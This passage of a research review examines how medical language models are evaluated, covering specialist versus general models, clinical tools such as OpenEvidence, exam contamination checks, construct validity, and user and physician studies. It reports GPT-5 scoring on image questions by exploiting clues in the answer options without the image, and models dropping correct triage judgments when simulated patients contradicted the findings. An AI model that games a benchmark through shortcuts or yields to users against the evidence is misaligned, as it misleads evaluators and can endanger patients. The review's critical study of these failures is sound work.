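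The researchers chose prompts separately for each model because a prompt that suits one may not suit another. They tried up to 110 combinations of format and examples on a set of practice questions and used the best one for the test. They counted a win or a loss only when the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

With three examples in the prompt, the medical language models beat their base models in 12.1 percent of comparisons, tied in 49.8 percent and lost in 38.2 percent. The two image models did not consistently improve on their base models either. With no examples, the medical language models won 9.4 percent of comparisons under the fair procedure. The figure rose to 70.5 percent under a looser method, in which the researchers chose the prompt to suit the medical model alone and counted any difference in accuracy, however small.

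The losses probably overstate the harm from medical training. The main test required a model's text to match the correct answer almost exactly, so a model could lose points for its wording. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the models to choosing an option letter, losses fell to 14.7 percent and ties rose to 74.1 percent. It is safer to conclude that the extra training usually made no measurable difference. They point out that the general models' original training may already have included much of the same medical literature.

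*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) added questions based on clinical notes, because medical training might help with tasks other than exam questions. On the note-based questions, the medical models did better than their general counterparts in 26.7 percent of comparisons and worse in 56.7 percent. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the task itself, the medical versions had an average accuracy advantage of 1.6 percent on knowledge questions and no significant advantage on questions about notes. The two studies tested fairly small open models on questions with fixed answers, so they can't show what Google's own training did for Med-PaLM 2.

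More recent medical models compare better with their base models. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on a suite of medical benchmarks and ranked them by win rate, a weighted measure of how often a model outscores the others. MedGemma 27B, Google's medical version of its open model Gemma 3, had a win rate of 0.502, against 0.461 for Gemma 3. The smallest version of MedGemma had a win rate of 0.378, against 0.321 for its base model.

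Better training is one likely reason for the change since 2024, and grading may be another. Warner and colleagues noticed that medical models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions, so they wrote a grader that accepts a correct answer in several forms. But they chose one prompt per benchmark rather than one per model, which increases the chance that a prompt happens to favor either general or medical models.

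Large general models still led the suite. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest on the tasks with checkable answers, at 0.663, well above any medical model. On open-ended tasks, which other language models graded, the medical model Baichuan M3 came third with 0.568, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own base model, Qwen3 235B, which scored 0.516. Baichuan M3 was marginally behind Qwen3 on the checkable tasks, so its training seems to have improved its written answers more than its knowledge.

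Many newer studies repeat the flaw of the 2023 comparison, whether general or medical models score higher. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones, although MedGemma 27B often came second. The researchers warn that the models differed in age and scale, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning is ineffective. *GastroGPT* describes a customized model that scored 8.1 out of 10 on simulated gastroenterology cases, against 5.2 for GPT-4 and 7.0 for Claude. The study compared finished systems on only ten cases, and the general models are now old.

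### Clinical products and general chatbots

Doctors usually choose between products, such as a general chatbot and OpenEvidence, rather than between a model and its fine-tuned version. OpenEvidence answers clinical questions from the medical literature, and a JMIR news article by Spichak cites a company estimate that 40 percent of physicians use it. OpenEvidence and similar tools combine a language model with a search of selected medical sources, so comparing one with a chatbot tests the whole product rather than the effect of medical training.

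Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared OpenEvidence and a competitor, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general models scored higher than the clinical tools on 1,000 items from MedQA and HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with grading criteria. A Nature Medicine reviewer objected that an OpenAI model had graded answers to an OpenAI benchmark on which another OpenAI model ranked near the top. The journal's *Peer Review File* also records complaints that the public questions could have been in the models' training data, and that the researchers had queried the clinical tools through a web browser and the general models through a programming interface.

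In response, the researchers added 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked its internal version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52, while OpenEvidence averaged 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or hallucinations.

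A larger study from June 2026 found the opposite. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialties, again without knowing which system had produced each one. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking.

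OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2 percent of the 12,000 physicians contacted completed it. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, though by less, so user loyalty does not fully explain the result. It is harder to know what the ratings measure. The median physician took 127 seconds to compare two answers on all five criteria, which leaves little time to check facts. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources, yet the physicians in this main analysis saw the answers without their citations. Length also affected the ratings. All four systems had positive accuracy scores when their answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4 percent of its comparisons.

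Each study drew its real clinical questions from users of the kind of product that won. Clinicians may ask a chatbot different questions than they ask a literature tool, and each product may suit its own users. That can't fully explain the conflicting results, because OpenEvidence also won on 187 HealthBench questions in Feng and colleagues' study, whereas Vishwanath and colleagues had found the general models ahead on HealthBench. The judging method probably matters too, since Vishwanath and colleagues scored each answer separately against set criteria, while Feng and colleagues asked which of two answers was better. The products had also changed between the studies. The results depend so much on the setup that neither study settles which kind of product gives doctors better answers.

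### Images and small models

Specialist models have a clearer advantage on some medical images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper mainly about stress tests of medical benchmarks, includes a table comparing models that write reports on chest X-rays. The table's main measure, RadCliQ, estimates how many errors a radiologist would find in a model's report, based on the report's similarity to one by a radiologist. The table gives the inverse of RadCliQ, so higher is better. RadGraph F1 measures how well the findings in the two reports agree, from 0 to 1.

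| Model | Type | 1/RadCliQ | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedVERSA | Specialist | 1.103 | 0.273 |
| MAIRA-2 | Specialist | 0.694 | 0.131 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.670 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 0.648 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 | General | 0.628 | 0.140 |

MedVERSA is far ahead on both measures. GPT-5 does slightly worse than the older GPT-4o, so progress in general models had not carried over to this task. MAIRA-2, Microsoft's radiology model, barely beats GPT-4o on one measure and scores below it on the other, so specialization did not guarantee better results. Gu and colleagues took the figures for both specialist models from a public leaderboard rather than running the models themselves. Both measures give higher scores to reports that resemble a radiologist's, which helps a model that has learned to write in that style. The table includes no general model from 2026.

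According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma, a specialist model, also outperformed much larger general models on medical image tasks and lost little of its general ability. Its smallest version needed about one five-hundredth of the computation of the most compute-intensive model in the comparison. That matters to hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own computers but can't run a very large model there.

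The largest general models are now the stronger choice for exam questions and other written problems with checkable answers. Medical training is most useful when the model has to be small or the task is to interpret images, and it may also improve open-ended answers. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes a system in which a general model interprets the case and divides up the work, specialist models read the scans and physiological signals, and clinicians take part in the decision.

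## What medical exam scores say about the care of patients

Researchers have compared general and specialist models mostly on exam questions, but the results matter to patients only if higher scores go with better care. Critics doubt that they do. A model may have seen the questions during training, or it may rely on clues in the answer options, which patients don't provide. The exam may also leave out much of what doctors do. Even when a model can produce the right answer, it may fail to convey it to the person asking.

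### Whether GPT-4 had seen the questions

OpenAI has not published a list of GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't search it for exam questions. Microsoft's researchers described the data in two ways. The NEJM article said it consisted entirely of open information from the internet, but in their exam study that same month, Nori and colleagues wrote that it was "both publicly available and privately licensed". They argued that the official questions were behind a paywall and so were unlikely to be in the data. That argument is weaker if OpenAI also paid for data, although there is no evidence that it licensed these questions.

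The researchers also looked for signs of memorization with a method they called MELD, the memorization effects Levenshtein detector. The program cuts a question in half, gives GPT-4 the first half and has it continue for the length of the second. It then compares the continuation with the real text:

similarity = 2M / T

Here M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in the two texts. If each text has 200 characters and 190 of them match, the similarity is 380/400, or 0.95, which is the threshold for a near-exact match.

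On SQuAD 2.0, a public reading-comprehension benchmark, GPT-4 reproduced 17 percent of the questions with 99 percent overlap. On the two official USMLE sets, it did not reach even 50 percent overlap on any question. Nori and colleagues say that MELD has high precision, meaning that a question it flags was very probably in the training data, but unknown recall, meaning that nobody knows how many such questions it misses. A model could learn an answer from an exam question without being able to reproduce the wording, or learn it from a student's paraphrase on a forum. The USMLE result is therefore only weak evidence that the questions were absent from the training data.

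GPT-4 scored almost the same on the official sample exam, which was freely available, as on the official self-assessments, which were behind a paywall. If exposure to public questions had raised its score much, it would probably have done better on the sample exam, unless those questions were harder.

Stronger evidence comes from Japan's national medical licensing exam of February 2024, which took place after o1-preview's training data ended. For their 2024 study of the model, Nori and colleagues removed questions with images or several correct answers and gave it the remaining 275 in Japanese. It answered 270 (98.2 percent) correctly. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released three months before the exam, scored 92.7 percent with Medprompt. Neither model could have memorized these questions, so recall of leaked questions can't be the main reason for their high scores. MedQA scores could still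 be somewhat inflated, because its questions have been public for years.

### Right answers without the picture

In the March 2023 study, GPT-4 had no access to the photographs, scans and charts that some exam questions refer to. It still correctly answered 69.75 percent of the 314 such questions in the self-assessment, about 20 points below its score on text-only questions. Nori and colleagues credited its logical reasoning and test-taking strategies. In their example, a man has had heartburn for ten years after late meals and spicy food, and the question refers to a photograph of his esophagus. GPT-4 explained that the history was enough and chose the usual cause of acid reflux, a valve that relaxes when it should not, as a doctor could reasonably have done.

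By 2025, Microsoft researchers were treating such success as a warning. Gu and colleagues, including Eric Horvitz, who also co-wrote the 2023 study, ran stress tests in which they removed the images from two sets of image-based medical questions. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9 to 67.6 percent on questions from NEJM, but only from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on questions from JAMA, another medical journal. GPT-5 could evidently answer many of the JAMA questions without the picture.

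The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so random guessing would score 20 percent. They also changed the options to find out what GPT-5 was relying on.

| Version of the 175 questions | GPT-5 with the image | GPT-5 without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options in a new order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
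| All four wrong options replaced with ones from other questions | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5 answered about 66 of the original questions correctly, compared with 35 expected from guessing. When the wrong options were replaced, it did no better than guessing. A model that had simply memorized the answers should still have recognized them among unfamiliar options. The original set of options therefore seems to have contained clues to the answer, perhaps because exam writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. Gu and colleagues suggest that learned associations between questions and options, or knowledge of which diagnoses are common, could also help a model answer without the image.

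Reordering the answer options is less informative. GPT-5 then answered ten fewer questions correctly without the image and eight more with it, and the researchers suggest that the gain may be due to chance. The drop is probably not entirely due to chance, because other models also lost accuracy without the image.

In another test, the researchers replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model had learned to associate certain images with certain answers, but they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret.

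Clues in the text are often legitimate evidence. Doctors are supposed to consider a patient's history and the frequency of diseases, and doing so helps answer the heartburn question. This defense is weaker for the 175 questions, because the researchers had chosen ones without such clues, and doctors in a clinic have no list of options to draw clues from. But the prompt told the models to reply only with an option, so a model that made its best guess was doing what the user had asked. GPT-4o often refused to answer without the image and scored 3.4 percent. Refusing would usually be the better response to a missing scan in a hospital, but the benchmark counts it as a failure.

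### What the exam is supposed to measure

An exam free of leaks and shortcuts could still be the wrong test. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Deborah Raji, Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer applied the idea to medical AI in a 2025 editorial in the journal NEJM AI, *It's Time to Bench the Medical Exam Benchmark*. Their argument, as Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* presents it together with an interview with Raji, runs roughly as follows:

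1. Much of the optimism about medical language models rests on exam scores, and hospitals are now deploying the models.
2. In hospitals, the models would summarize conversations, write prescriptions and talk to patients, and exams test none of this.
3. Exams also simplify medical decisions, which in real cases need more nuanced judgment, and they reflect what physicians know rather than what nurses and other staff know.
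4. The less a test resembles the setting where a system will work, the less it reveals about how the system will fail there.
5. Exam scores therefore can't establish clinical ability, and researchers should build tests from the tasks and questions that arise in actual use.

In the Medprompt paper, Nori and colleagues conceded that exam questions "do not capture the range and complexity of medical tasks" in practice, and that high scores do not demonstrate real-world efficacy. In March 2023, however, they had written that GPT-4's skills, "particularly on USMLE Step 3", suggested that it could contribute to clinical reasoning and daily medical work. The part of Step 3 that most resembles a doctor's work is a set of 13 computer simulations in which the candidate manages a patient as the case develops. Microsoft tested GPT-4 only on the multiple-choice questions.

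One reply to the editorial is that medical knowledge is necessary even if it is not sufficient. A model that failed the USMLE would be a poor choice for advising doctors, so a low score is useful for ruling models out. When OpenEvidence, the literature tool, announced a perfect USMLE score in 2025, people widely shared it as proof of the tool's ability. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, asks whether those people would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if the tool had done badly. Critics can be selective too, and a bad score on an artificial test needs as much scrutiny as a good one. Kucharski quotes researchers who found that a reported failure of AI triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, depended heavily on the format of the test.

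Raji also says that multiple-choice questions don't indicate how well real doctors perform. The argument holds even if exam scores do predict this, because the prediction relies on other abilities that medical graduates normally have, such as noticing that a patient is frightened or that a test result is missing. A language model can have the knowledge without those abilities. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025), which Raji co-wrote, makes this point and proposes a test. Researchers would match MedQA cases with the records of similar real patients and check whether models that do well on the MedQA cases also do well on the real ones. Psychologists call this criterion validity, and they check it for a depression questionnaire by comparing its scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses. From initial experiments with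 clinical data, Alaa and colleagues report significant gaps in the validity of popular medical benchmarks.

Later tests had similar results. BRIDGE, a benchmark from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, uses text from health records, case reports and consultations. According to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), leading models can score about 92 on medical exams but reach only 44.8 percent on BRIDGE. The tasks and scoring differ, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how much exams overstate ability.

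In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) made a closer comparison by giving seven models the same cases in a clean version and a more realistic one. On clean cases, five of the models correctly judged what was most urgent in 39 of 40. The researchers then made patients contradict the clinical findings, for example by denying that they drank when blood tests pointed to alcohol damage. GPT-5 abandoned 27 percent of its correct judgments, compared with 6 percent for DeepSeek. A small Qwen model abandoned 27 percent and its medically fine-tuned version 50 percent, so medical training seems to have made that model easier to mislead. Each test had only 40 cases, and the researchers wrote the contradictions themselves.

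Exam scoring also treats all mistakes alike. On MedQA, missing a bleed in the brain lowers the score as much as forgetting an enzyme. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that safe triage depends on weighing mistakes differently, because one missed emergency can do more harm than many unnecessary scans. Japan's licensing exam partly accounts for this by failing any candidate who chooses four or more "forbidden" options. Microsoft did not apply that rule to o1-preview, though the model gave only five wrong answers and so had few chances to break it.

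Sivanathan and colleagues also describe a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. Models given the complete history held off on a decision in 5.2 percent of cases. With only a fifth of the information, they did so in just 13.8 percent. Exam questions can't reveal this weakness because they include all the information needed to answer them.

### Patients and doctors using the models

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford (2026) tested whether a model's medical knowledge helps the person using it. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or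 whatever they normally would, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. Participants using the same models named one in less than 34.5 percent of cases, significantly less often than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Participants with a model chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 percent of cases, about as often as the control group.

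In the transcripts, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in only 65.7 percent of its conversations with participants, compared with 94.7 percent of cases when it worked alone. Participants often left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the information. Participants also left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were not much better than chance at choosing among them. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

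Bean and colleagues also tested how well exam scores predicted these results, using 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while its users scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients, but these simulated patients did better than the real people and predicted their results poorly.

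The participants were paid volunteers imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or less clearly. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the figures may not apply to current chatbots. The study's more lasting result is that neither the exam questions nor the simulated patients revealed the problem.

Doctors know which details matter, so they should have less trouble using a model, and the evidence for them is more favorable. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through five written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The cases required decisions about treatment and follow-up, and expert graders scored the answers. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0 percent and those without it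 35.7 percent. The estimated benefit was 6.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.2. Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may account for part of the gain.

GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 percent, so the physicians added nothing measurable to its score. In an earlier trial on diagnosis, 50 physicians scored 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Doctors, too, can evidently fail to benefit from a model's knowledge. Both trials used tidy written cases, which suit a model better than an incomplete record or a confused patient.

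Results from working clinics are harder to interpret. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of a language model that advised clinicians at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Its advice followed local guidelines in 99 percent of cases, but 7.8 percent of encounters included a harmful recommendation. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice at least partly in 59 percent of those encounters, or nearly 5 percent of the total, though follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Sivanathan and colleagues also cite a review of 4,609 studies up to late 2025 that found only 19 prospective randomized trials with real-world data.

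### Microsoft's test of step-by-step diagnosis

Microsoft's researchers later built a test that addresses several of these objections. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori, Mayank Daswani and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases published in NEJM into simulated consultations. A doctor or AI system starts with a short summary and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case and reveals a finding only on request. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one. The benchmark also adds up the cost of visits and tests, so a system that orders every test does poorly on cost.

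The researchers also introduced the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a program that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another picks tests that would distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth keeps track of the cost, and the last checks the panel's work. Like Medprompt, MAI-DxO does not change the model.

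| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO | 80% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the lead over the physicians came from o3. In its standard setting, MAI-DxO improved accuracy by only about one percentage point but cut the cost of diagnosis by about 70 percent. The panel mainly helped by reducing the number of tests the model ordered.

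The comparison with physicians is much less fair. They were generalists working on cases that NEJM had chosen because they were difficult, and in practice many would have consulted a specialist. They also had to work without colleagues, reference books, search engines or AI tools. The researchers had a reason to ban searching, since a doctor might have found the published case, but the 20 percent figure is still weak evidence of how doctors perform at work.

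When someone orders a test that the published case does not mention, the gatekeeper returns a plausible, invented result. This avoids giving away which tests mattered, but it makes part of the evidence fictional. The recorded costs also leave out waiting times and the discomfort or danger of a test.

The cases still come from doctors who had already examined the patients and written up the findings clearly. MAI-DxO has to choose which questions to ask, an advance on MedQA, but it doesn't have to get the answers from someone who is frightened, forgetful or unwilling to say how much they drink. The benchmark also includes no healthy people or patients with common, harmless complaints, so it can't measure how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone who only needed reassurance.
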